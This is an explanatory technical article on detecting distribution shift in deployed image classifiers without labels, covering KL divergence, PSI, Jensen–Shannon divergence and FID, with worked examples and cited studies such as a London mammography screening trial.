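# Detecting distribution shift with KL divergence and the Fréchet Inception Distance

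## The problem: noticing changed data without labels

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data that represents a model's normal conditions and the distribution of data the model meets in deployment. It matters because a test score holds only for data like the test data. An image classifier that gets 98% of its test pictures right may do much worse on pictures from another camera. Its operators may never find out, because measuring accuracy requires labels (the correct answers), and in deployment labels tend to come late or not at all. The usual alternative is to compare the two sets of data directly. Two measures used for this are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Each reduces two collections of data to one number, which is zero when the collections match and tends to grow as they differ more.

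### A screening model in London

In November 2023 Google's mammography AI started reading X-rays from routine breast screening in a trial at 12 sites across London. Its output did not affect anyone's care. The system gives each case a score and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score passes a threshold, which the team had set using images from about 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about two weeks the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%.

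Nobody could know yet whether the system was wrong about the extra women. British screening invites women every three years, and the study's full standard for a correct answer requires 39 months of follow-up, long enough to catch cancers that appear between screens or at the next one. The team therefore used the recall rate, which needs no diagnosis, as a stand-in and moved the threshold. Recall dropped to 6.7% and 10.0%.

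Later they checked the system against the cancers that the same round of screening had found. Its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than one without) was 0.98, the same as on the old data, so it still ranked cancers above healthy tissue as well as before. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, which lowered the specificity, the share of healthy women whom the system does not recall. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to a combination of newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more selective about recalls, and a different mix of cases. The machines alone could change the recall rate substantially. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

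Late labels are normal in medicine. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* points out that tracking a deployed model's accuracy means following individual patients, possibly for years and with tests they would not otherwise have, which may be too expensive. Staff also cannot rely on spotting changes in the images by eye. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found up to seven software versions in use for a single model of machine. They also describe an earlier case in which an upgrade barely changed how the images looked but made an AI recall about four times as many cases.

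### What can change: inputs, labels or the link between them

Let x be an input, y its label, p the reference distribution and q the distribution in deployment. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between p and q.

- Covariate shift: q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). A hospital buys a sharper scanner, and the same tumours turn up in crisper pictures.
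- Label shift: q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). A clinic starts taking sicker patients, so more of its images show cancer, but each cancer looks the way cancers always did.
- Concept shift: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). A second hospital grades more strictly and gives the same image a different label.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that much of the literature assumes either covariate shift or label shift, because correcting for a shift requires some assumption about it. Real shifts are seldom purely one or the other. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model from Duke University at Emory University. At Duke, 36 of the 78 test cases were malignant (46%), compared with 27 of 103 at Emory (26%), which suggests label shift. Emory's patients were also younger, and a larger share of them were Black, so the images within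 each class had probably changed too. For concept shift, *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of health centres in one international project that follow slightly different annotation policies or grading scales. Correcting for this may require labelling the data again by hand.

The factoring also shows which shifts a monitor could detect without labels. Covariate shift changes the input distribution by definition. Label shift usually changes it too, since q(x) is the sum over all labels of q(y) p(x | y). But if concept shift changes only how labels depend on inputs, the inputs keep their old distribution, and so does everything a network computes from them.

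### From pixels to probabilities

A monitor can compare raw images, but more often it compares what a network computes from them. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) uses a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, as one of its classifiers. A chest X-ray enters this network as 224 by 224 grey values, about 50,000 numbers. Successive layers transform these values, and the next-to-last (penultimate) layer holds just 1,024 numbers, called the image's latent features or its embedding. None of the 1,024 numbers has a name or an obvious meaning, but together they are the final layer's only input.

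For each finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, the final layer takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 features and adds a constant. The result, called a logit, can be any number, and a fixed S-shaped function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the probability into a yes or a no. Each finding gets its own probability because an X-ray can show several at once. When classes exclude one another, a function called softmax makes their probabilities add up to one.

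The network produces one feature vector and one set of probabilities for each image, and these provide little evidence about shift on their own. For 2,000 images, the features form a cloud of 2,000 points in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the probabilities for each finding form a histogram. These histograms show the prediction distribution, which is how the model's outputs are spread over a whole dataset.

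The distribution of a model's predictions can carry a lot of information about lost performance, even without labels. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a mammography model's threshold on images from one maker's scanner, then ran the model on images from other makers' scanners. On one of the new scanners, Youden's index, which is sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) plus specificity minus one, was only 0.295. Mapping the new scores back onto the reference distribution, without using labels, raised it to 0.651. The same correction barely changed the index on two other scanners. The correction assumes that the new site has roughly the same mix of patients. If the new site had twice as much cancer, the mapping would hide that difference.

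Monitors used in practice often track both features and predictions. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays that uses a sliding time window to compare latent features, predicted probabilities and image file headers with reference data.

### One odd image or a changed batch

Formally, this is a two-sample problem. The reference set contains n inputs drawn from p, preferably ones the model did not train on, and the deployment window contains m recent inputs drawn from q. A two-sample test uses only these samples to evaluate the null hypothesis that p(x) = q(x) against the alternative that they differ.

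With m = 1, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, the problem becomes anomaly detection, which means deciding whether a single input is an outlier. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) call the two approaches window-level and sample-level detection. They are different tasks, because a window can shift without containing a single strange image. If the share of cancers doubles, for example, every cancer in the window may still look ordinary. An upside-down X-ray is an outlier, but it hardly changes the distribution.

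Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. One network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% accuracy on the collection it was trained on to 84.4% on one of the new ones. They also tried six methods that score images one at a time, which had trouble telling new from old, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally did better as the window grew, though unevenly. One caught most shifted windows even at 16 images, while another caught few until it had more. These detection rates count only shifted windows, so a detector that flagged every window would also score well. Window-level methods also add a delay, since they can't report anything until the window fills.

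KL divergence and FID are window-level measures. They describe collections of images, so a large value does not identify any particular image as the cause.

### Where the two measures come from

The KL divergence comes from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Kullback and Leibler (1951) presented their work in *On information and sufficiency* as a generalization of Shannon's definition of information. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under the distribution it was drawn from and its probability under another. If the distributions are equal, the ratio is always one and the average is zero. If they are far apart, a few observations are enough to tell which distribution they came from. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number, so the KL divergence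 is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its most direct use in monitoring is on prediction distributions, where the probabilities are easy to estimate because there are only a handful of classes or bins.

FID is much newer and was designed for a different purpose. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to score generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. A generated face has no correct answer to compare it with, so they compared a set of generated images with a set of real ones, after passing both through Inception, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. To check the measure, they gradually distorted real images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage. FID also rose when they mixed general photographs into a collection of celebrity faces, which is effectively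 a distribution shift.

FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who in 1957 studied a distance between two probability distributions. This distance is the smallest typical (root-mean-square) gap that can be achieved by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other. For two Gaussians (bell curves, in any number of dimensions), it can be computed from their means and covariances alone. FID is the square of this distance for Gaussians fitted to Inception features. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces this history.

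The FID calculation doesn't require either set of images to be synthetic. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (2021) used it to measure the gap between training and test images, with features from a different network, ResNet-50. *Detecting Domain Shift in Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2024) came closer to monitoring by taking the features from the monitored model itself, which classifies scanned tissue slides. It proposed the resulting distance as a sign that the model is losing performance on new data. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) reported an FID of about 252 between its training and test images and called the discrepancy profound.

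### Changed, by how much, and does it matter?

People who monitor a model want to know whether the data distribution has changed, by how much, and whether the change harms the model. These questions need different evidence.

A two-sample test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the distribution has changed. Two batches from the same source almost never match exactly, so the test reports a change only when the difference is larger than sampling chance would likely produce. With enough data, it will detect even differences too small to matter.

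A divergence or distance estimates how far the distribution has moved, but the number has no natural unit. An FID of 252 suggests that two sets of infrared images are very different, but it can't show how many wakes a detector will miss. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that the single number also doesn't show where two distributions differ, only that they do.

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model's errors, so establishing harm requires labels or an assumption that substitutes for them. The answer also depends on which errors one counts. In London, the specificity showed a lot of harm even though the AUC showed none. Rabanser and colleagues stress that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign.

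Badea and colleagues deliberately created a benign shift in the features of their chest X-ray classifiers. The final layer maps 1,024 features to 18 outputs, so the features can move in many directions without changing any output. In six trials, the team moved the features along such directions by up to the typical length of a feature vector. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the logits raised none because each image's outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error.

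## Choosing what to compare: inputs, latent features or predictions

A monitor can compare reference and deployment data as raw inputs, latent features, predicted probabilities or predicted classes, and this choice largely determines which shifts it can detect.

Raw inputs keep all the information, including much that is irrelevant to the task. For example, shifting an image one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. A few thousand images are also far too few to estimate how the roughly 50,000 pixel values of a chest X-ray vary together, and Rabanser and colleagues got poor results from joint tests on raw pixels.

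Latent features are much more compact than inputs, yet they contain everything that can affect the model's predictions, because they are the final layer's only input. They lose any information the network has learned to discard. For example, encoding a patient's sex may do little to help a network detect pneumonia, so the features may omit it, though they may also retain it.

Probabilities keep the model's confidence, but two X-rays with very different features can get the same probabilities. Predicted classes also discard the confidence. If sick patients' scores fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the number of positive predictions stays the same, even though the model is now close to missing those patients.

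### Processing can hide a change but can't create one

The data-processing inequality makes this loss precise. Let f be any fixed processing step, such as a network, and let p_f and q_f be the distributions of f(x) when x comes from the reference distribution p or the deployment distribution q. Then

KL(q_f ‖ p_f) ≤ KL(q ‖ p).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, explain the data-processing inequality as a limit on telling two distributions apart. Transforming the data cannot make them easier to distinguish, because the KL divergence between inputs is the sum of two non-negative parts. These are the divergence between the outputs and the average divergence between the deployment and reference inputs that produce the same output. A monitor that compares only outputs misses the second part.

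For example, a histogram might divide a classifier's scores into four equal-width bins from 0 to 1. In the reference set the bins hold 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the cases, and in deployment they hold 25% each. The KL divergence of the deployment scores from the reference scores is 0.22 (in natural logarithms). But with a threshold of 0.5, half the predictions are positive in both datasets, so the KL divergence between the predicted classes is zero.

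If the output distributions differ, the input distributions must differ too, but the inputs may still have changed when the output distributions match. The KL divergence between the outputs equals the divergence between the inputs only when all inputs that share an output also have the same ratio of q to p, a condition called sufficiency. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) credits this result to Kullback and Leibler's original paper.

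Gerchinovitz and colleagues state the inequality for a family of divergences that doesn't include the Fréchet distance. Multiplying every feature by ten loses no information, but it multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100 because it is a squared distance.

The inequality is about the true distributions, and a monitor has only samples, so raw inputs are not always the best thing to compare. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, compared two sets of handwritten digits after removing fives from one of them. When they removed half of the fives, a test on a small classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the pixels, although the pixels contained all the information. The classifier had already reduced each picture to roughly its digit label, and the shift was in how often each label occurred.

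### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues start with the example of a pneumonia classifier that was new in August. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Their method, black-box shift detection, shows when such a change reflects a change in the true class proportions. It needs nothing from the model except its predictions.

Assume label shift, so that the images within each class keep their distribution. A fixed model then keeps its error rates within each class. If ŷ is the predicted class, this means q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y), and summing over the true classes gives

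q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

The predicted class proportions equal a matrix C times the true class proportions. Each column of C is for one true class and lists how often the model predicts each class for members of that class. C is a confusion matrix scaled so that each column sums to 1, and a team can estimate it from labelled reference data.

Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, it flags 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of them. If 80% are sick, it flags 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. The share flagged is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the share who are sick, so if we know only that the model flagged 76%, we can calculate that 80% are sick.

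Lipton and colleagues prove that if C is invertible and the reference data include every class that occurs in deployment, the class proportions have changed if and only if the predicted proportions have. Since C is the same for both datasets, multiplying by C turns equal class proportions into equal predicted proportions, and multiplying by its inverse does the reverse. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since even a two-class model that gets every case wrong has an invertible C.

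The result fails if C is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Suppose the model flags 60% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. Both columns of C are then (0.6, 0.4), and the predictions split 60/40 whether 5% or 95% of the patients are sick. With three or more classes, C can be singular even if all its columns differ. If the predictions for class 3 are distributed like the average of those for classes 1 and 2, replacing ten members of class 1 and ten of class 2 with twenty of class 3 doesn't change the expected predictions.

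A nearly singular confusion matrix also makes shift hard to detect. If a model is right 55% of the time in both classes, a rise of 30 percentage points in the share of sick patients raises the share flagged by only 3 points, which sampling noise can easily hide. The matrix's smallest singular value measures how far it is from being singular, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the model for which this value is largest. In their digit experiment, the value was lower after one pass through the training data than after five, and the test was also weaker.

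Rare classes are a common cause of singular matrices, because a model may never pick a rare class as its top answer. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting top answers can solve this, since the model may still assign the rare class a higher probability on its own members than on other examples. Merging classes is another option.

All of this depends on the label-shift assumption. In the example above, a 76/24 split could also come from a population that is still half sick, if a new scanner cut the share of healthy patients the model classifies correctly from 80% to 38%. Two changes can also cancel out. If the share of sick patients rises to 80% while the model's detection rate among them falls to 64%, the split stays at about 55/45. A changed split still proves that the inputs changed, by the argument of the previous section, but it doesn't show how they changed.

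### Outputs catch changes in class mix, features catch changes in appearance

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of monitoring. One test compared the task model's output probabilities class by class, and the other compared latent features using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between samples based on a similarity function. They resampled chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to create shifts in disease frequency, scanner or patient sex, then ran each test 200 times.

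The output test was clearly better at detecting changes in class proportions. With 1,000 test images, the feature tests caught fewer than half of these shifts on average. When the images themselves changed, the feature tests did better. With 250 mammography exams, the output test caught 25% of scanner shifts, while tests on features from trained networks caught at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output test caught under 5% of shifts in the ratio of women to men.

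The choice of network also mattered. The task model's own features often missed changes in the sex ratio, which Roschewitz and colleagues attribute to training that favours features useful for the task. Networks trained without labels to produce general descriptions of images did much better, detecting on average 85% of these shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The team recommends running both tests and correcting for the added risk of false alarms. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every shift they tried more than 80% of the time.

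That favors comparing features if the aim is to catch any change at all. The case is weaker if the aim is to catch harmful changes, since a change in the sex ratio that doesn't affect the outputs may not affect the model's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on output probabilities and on latent features, across 14 shifts in data given to models that classify rows of a table. They counted seven of the shifts as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. On average, the feature test raised an alarm 90% of the time for the harmful shifts and 63% of the time for the benign ones, compared with 88% and 53% for the probability test. The probability test was slightly more selective, but both tests often raised alarms about shifts that did little or no damage.

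### Three quantities called "KL between predictions"

People use the phrase "KL divergence between predictions" for three quantities, and one of them can't detect distribution shift at all.

- **Class-proportion KL** compares how often the model predicts each class in two datasets. In the example above, the divergence of the 76/24 split from the 55/45 split is 0.095. The true class proportions moved from 50/50 to 80/20, a divergence of 0.193, so the model's errors hid about half of it. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that make decisions, which compares the same kind of counts, in windows of 50 items, using a chi-squared test instead of KL.
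- **Score-histogram KL** takes one output at a time, such as the probability of pneumonia, and compares its histogram over the deployment window with its histogram over the reference set. A model with 18 outputs gives 18 divergences. This can reveal a change in confidence that leaves the predicted classes alone.
- **Between-model KL** gives the same input to two models and compares their two probability vectors. Engineers use it to check, for example, whether a compressed network still behaves like the original. It measures a change of model. If the model is frozen, comparing it with its earlier self gives zero on every input, however much the data have shifted.

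*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses predictions to decide when to reset a network that keeps adjusting some of its own parameters on unlabelled deployment images. These adjustments can gradually ruin the network, so an earlier method, RDumb, restores the original parameters at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. RDumb++ tries to restore them only when needed. For each image, it computes the KL divergence between the current probability vector and a reference vector that represents the model's past predictions. It then subtracts a running mean of these divergences and divides by their running standard deviation. If the result is too large, it resets the model.

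This resembles class-proportion KL because the reference vector summarises many past predictions, but here it is compared with the prediction for a single image. If past predictions were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction would have a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9, even without any shift. The raw divergence therefore means very little without the running mean and standard deviation. With an evenly spread reference, the divergence equals ln 1000 minus the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty), so a KL detector would be equivalent to an entropy detector.

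Mishra tested both versions on nine streams of a million images with constantly changing corruptions such as fog and frost. With full resets, the KL version averaged 43.75% accuracy and the entropy version 44.20%, compared with 41.61% for fixed resets. This suggests the trigger helps decide when to reset. The results don't show how often the trigger corresponds to a change in the data, because the model also changes and either change can move the score. A running average also follows the data, so a slow shift can go undetected. A monitor for distribution shift is easier to interpret with a frozen model and a fixed reference set.

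### What is lost by comparing one dimension at a time

Score-histogram KL, like any comparison that takes each dimension separately, ignores how the dimensions vary together. Suppose a chest X-ray model predicts an enlarged heart in 20% of the reference images and fluid around the lungs in the same 20%. In deployment, it still predicts each finding in 20% of images, but never both in the same image. Each finding's histogram is unchanged, so both divergences are zero and the comparison misses the change.

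With only two mutually exclusive classes, comparing each probability separately loses no information, because one probability determines the other. With 1,024 features, comparing each one separately can miss changes in the relationships between more than 500,000 pairs. The Fréchet distance keeps some of this information because it uses the covariance of every pair of features.

Separate comparisons are popular anyway because one-dimensional distributions are easy to estimate. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint tests, even after a strict correction for running many tests at once. Which approach works better seems to depend on what is being compared. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tried both on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with shifts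 that included noise, rotation and zoom. The table gives the AUC for telling shifted windows of 100 images from normal ones, using the ResNet-50 network.

| | Probabilities | Latent features |
|---|---|---|
| Each dimension separately (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| All dimensions jointly (MMD) | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Probabilities did better when tested one at a time and features did better when tested jointly, which suggests choosing the representation and the test together. The comparison between the two tests isn't entirely fair, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited MMD to 1,000 reference images to save computation, while the separate tests could use 49,000.

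### Choosing the reference set

The training set is usually a bad reference. Training fits a network to the training images, so the network tends to be more confident on them than on new images from the same source, and its features tend to separate their classes more cleanly. A monitor that uses the training images as its reference may then report a shift on the first day of deployment, even when the only difference is that the network hasn't trained on the new images.

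Held-out data avoid this problem. Roschewitz et al. and Rabanser et al. both drew their reference images from the validation split, and Lipton et al. estimated the confusion matrix on data that the classifier was not trained on. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, advises using training data only if nothing else is available.

A held-out set can still differ from the data it is supposed to match. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, even though researchers usually treat the two sets as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. It is therefore worth comparing the reference set with another batch of normal data before using the reference set to judge deployment data.

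The reference set also has to match the mix of cases in the window being tested. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a camera that photographs animals by day and night. A night-time window may contain only wolves and owls, which is normal, but it differs greatly from a reference set that also includes daytime pictures. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that an ordinary test would raise an alarm at every step, which would make it useless for finding unexpected changes. One solution is to compare night-time pictures only with other night-time pictures. Cobb and Van Looveren propose a more general one, in which the user names the conditions that may vary and the test reports only differences that those conditions can't explain, so an owl at noon should still raise an alarm.

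Seasons cause the same problem over a longer period. A pneumonia model's August predictions are a poor reference for January, because an ordinary winter would look like a shift. Predictions from the previous January would be better, if the hospital has them and nothing else important has changed since.

The reference images should go through the same cropping, resizing and brightness scaling as when the team measured the model's accuracy. If the production system later resizes images differently, the model's inputs have changed, and the monitor should report that. Recomputing the reference with the new resizing would hide the change. The team should remove differences that affect only the monitor, such as compression when the monitor reads compressed copies of the images but the model gets the originals.

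Sometimes the reference is out of date. *Renormaly* (2026) studied why systems that detect defective products by comparing an image's features with those of normal products fail after a change in how the images are taken. Rebuilding the reference without changing the network recovered most of the lost performance. So after a known change, such as a new camera, a new reference set may be enough to fix a feature-based monitor. But replacing the reference also makes the new conditions count as normal, so a team should first check the model's accuracy on labelled images from the new camera.

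## Computing KL divergence on predictions and features

Suppose a model sorts X-rays into three classes: routine, follow-up and urgent. On the reference set its predictions have the shares p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and in a recent deployment window they have the shares q = (0.55, 0.25, 0.20). The KL divergence of deployment from reference is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i) = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.70) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10).

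The three terms are −0.133, 0.056 and 0.139, which add up to 0.062. A class that shrinks contributes a negative term, but the total is never negative. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural; base-2 logarithms would give 0.089 bits.

The KL divergence can be read as the average evidence each prediction in the window provides for the new shares over the old ones, here 0.062 nats. Over 50 predictions, that adds up to about 3.1 nats, or odds of roughly 22 to 1.

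### Which direction to compute

Swapping the two distributions gives KL(p ‖ q) = 0.055. The two directions give similar values here because no class is rare in either dataset, but they differ more when a class is rare in one of them. If a class rises from 0.1% of predictions to 5%, KL(q ‖ p) is 0.148 and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.046. If the class falls from 5% to 0.1%, the two values are swapped.

Each direction of KL divergence weights the log-ratios by its first distribution. KL(q ‖ p) averages over deployment data, so it increases sharply when something that used to be rare becomes common. KL(p ‖ q) averages over reference data, so it increases sharply when something in that data disappears. If a class with a 5% share of the reference data vanishes and the other classes keep their relative proportions, KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.051, while KL(p ‖ q) is infinite.

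Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends KL(q ‖ p) as the default for monitoring because it measures how surprising the new data are under the old distribution. That seems right for a deployed model, which is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs than on the absence of familiar ones. But a class disappearing from the data can also indicate a problem, such as a broken data feed from one clinic. Ramazyan et al. (2026), in *Change Point Detection with Generative Models*, warn that either direction of the divergence alone may miss some changes, and give the sum of the two as an example of a score that covers both.

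### PSI and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

That sum, computed over a fixed set of classes or bins, is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether loan applicants still resemble the ones behind a credit-scoring model. Adding the two KL formulas gives

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i).

For the X-ray example, the terms are 0.036, 0.011 and 0.069, and PSI is 0.117, which a common rule of thumb labels moderate change. No term can be negative, so the terms show how much each class contributes. The urgent class accounts for 59% of the total, although its share moved by only 10 percentage points and the routine class's share moved by 15, because PSI gives extra weight to relative changes in small classes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single rare bin can dominate the index and cause a false alarm.

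The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids extreme ratios by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

In the example, m = (0.625, 0.225, 0.15) and JS is 0.0144. JS is zero when the distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when they have no class in common. For small shifts, JS is about one eighth of PSI (Tom, 2022, *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*). In the example, PSI is 0.117, and one eighth of that is 0.0146. The function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of JS, which here is 0.12 and could easily be mistaken for the PSI.

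### Binning a continuous score

Probabilities and logits are continuous, so a team has to divide their range into bins before applying these formulas. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* describes a common binning procedure, which works as follows for a classifier's score.

1. Sort the reference scores and find the nine values that split them into ten equal groups. These deciles are the bin edges.
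2. Extend the two outer bins to the ends of the scale, so that every future score falls into some bin.
3. Count the share of deployment scores in each bin, without moving the edges.
4. Apply the formula, with every p_i equal to 0.1.

Equal-width bins are simpler but often work badly. If a pneumonia model gives most patients a score below 0.1, nine of the ten bins will be nearly empty. Deciles can also fail. When a third of the scores are exactly zero, several deciles coincide, leaving fewer than ten bins, which Tom says happens often with skewed data. Ba notes that taking the bin edges from the reference data also makes PSI less symmetric than its formula suggests, because swapping the datasets moves the edges.

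The number of bins affects the result. Suppose a logit has a standard Gaussian distribution in the reference data, and its mean rises by half a standard deviation in deployment. The exact KL divergence is 0.125. If each bin holds an equal share of the reference data, the binned value is 0.075 with two bins, 0.104 with four, and 0.118 with ten. By the data-processing inequality, the binned value can't exceed the exact one, and with a single bin it is zero.

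With real samples, chance raises the estimate instead, because random mismatches add to the divergence even when there is no shift. When a window of 100 images is compared with a very large reference set, these mismatches add about 0.015 on average with four bins and 0.045 with ten. Going from four bins to ten in the example therefore adds 0.014 of real divergence and 0.030 of noise. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* notes that people often choose 10 or 20 bins without much justification. The number of bins has to stay the same from window to window for the values to be comparable.

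Binned KL also does not depend on the order of the bins. When Tom shuffled the rows of a ten-row table of shares, its PSI-type divergence stayed at 0.860, while a measure that uses the order fell from 0.495 to 0.053. In monitoring, scores moving from the lowest bin into the next one can therefore count as much as scores moving to the highest.

### Empty bins and how to handle them

If a bin is empty in the reference data but contains some deployment data, the ratio q_i/p_i divides by zero, so KL(q ‖ p) is infinite. If the bin is empty only in deployment, its term in KL(q ‖ p) is zero. PSI includes both directions, so it is infinite in either case. Zhao and Lai (2020) point out in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* that the simple estimate has infinite bias at any sample size, because empty bins are always possible.

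Empty bins can make PSI impossible to compute in practice. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian with 50, 100 or 1,000 draws from another Gaussian whose mean was between 0 and 2.5 standard deviations away. When an automatic rule chose equal-width bins, PSI was computable in only 4 of 1,800 runs, because all the others had at least one empty bin. Using four wide bins avoided most of these failures, though small samples with large shifts still often left a bin empty.

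To compare the remedies, suppose the X-ray model has a fourth class, "unreadable". The model never predicted this class on 1,000 reference images, where its class frequencies were p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0). It predicted the class twice in a window of 200 images, where the frequencies were q = (0.55, 0.25, 0.19, 0.01).

| Treatment of the empty class | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|
| Leave the zero | infinite |
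| Replace the zero with 0.0001 | 0.091 |
| Replace the zero with 0.000001 | 0.137 |
| Replace the zero with 0.0000000001 | 0.229 |
| Add half an image to every class in both datasets | 0.084 |
| Leave the term out | 0.045 |
| Merge "unreadable" with "urgent" | 0.062 |

Two images out of 200 can thus account for half the result or four fifths of it, depending on a constant that may have been chosen only to keep the program from crashing. Their share grows as the constant gets smaller.

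Adding a fraction of an image is easier to defend because its effect depends on the sample size. Half an image is about 0.05% of our 1,000 reference images but only 0.0005% of 100,000. This makes sense because a class's absence from 100,000 images is stronger evidence that it is rare than its absence from 1,000. The unstable population indicator, a modified PSI, similarly spreads one imaginary extra item evenly over all the bins.

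Leaving the term out is the worst option because it lowers the divergence just when something new has appeared, and Tom rightly calls it dubious. Merging gives a finite and stable value, but it hides the new class. Tom adds that merged bins may work for one sample and fail again on the next, and merging more bins then changes the measure.

Jensen–Shannon needs no fix for empty classes because the average m is zero only where both shares are zero. With the fourth class, JS is 0.0165, compared with 0.0144 after merging. Ba recommends it as the default when there are small categories. Its drawback is that a new class with share s can never contribute more than 0.35s. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* describes this as reduced sensitivity. That is a fair objection for rare classes, but it doesn't matter that JS is generally eight times smaller than PSI, since a team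 can lower its alarm threshold. If new classes are important, it's probably better to use JS for the overall shift and count new classes separately.

### Fitting Gaussians to latent features

Histograms don't work for latent features taken together. Splitting each of 1,024 features into just two bins would create more than 10^300 cells, and nearly all of them would be empty. A common shortcut is to assume that the features have a Gaussian distribution in both datasets. Let μ_p and Σ_p be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference features, μ_q and Σ_q those of the deployment features, and d the number of features. Then

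KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [ tr(Σ_p⁻¹ Σ_q) − d + (μ_q − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_p⁻¹ (μ_q − μ_p) + ln(det Σ_p / det Σ_q) ].

The trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and the determinants measure the change in spread and correlation. The term with the means measures how far the centre has moved, in units of the reference spread. With a single feature and equal variances, only this term remains. A shift of half a standard deviation then gives ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, the exact value in the binning example.

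KL divergence measures a shift in the mean relative to the spread, so even a small shift can add a lot in directions where the reference features hardly vary. Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 0.005 nats in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 50 nats in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01.

The formula assumes that both distributions are Gaussian. Many networks set negative values to zero before the penultimate features, so those features can't be exactly Gaussian. Features that separate classes well also tend to form several clusters, whereas a Gaussian has only one. When the features aren't Gaussian, the formula still compares their means and covariances on the KL scale, but it doesn't give their KL divergence.

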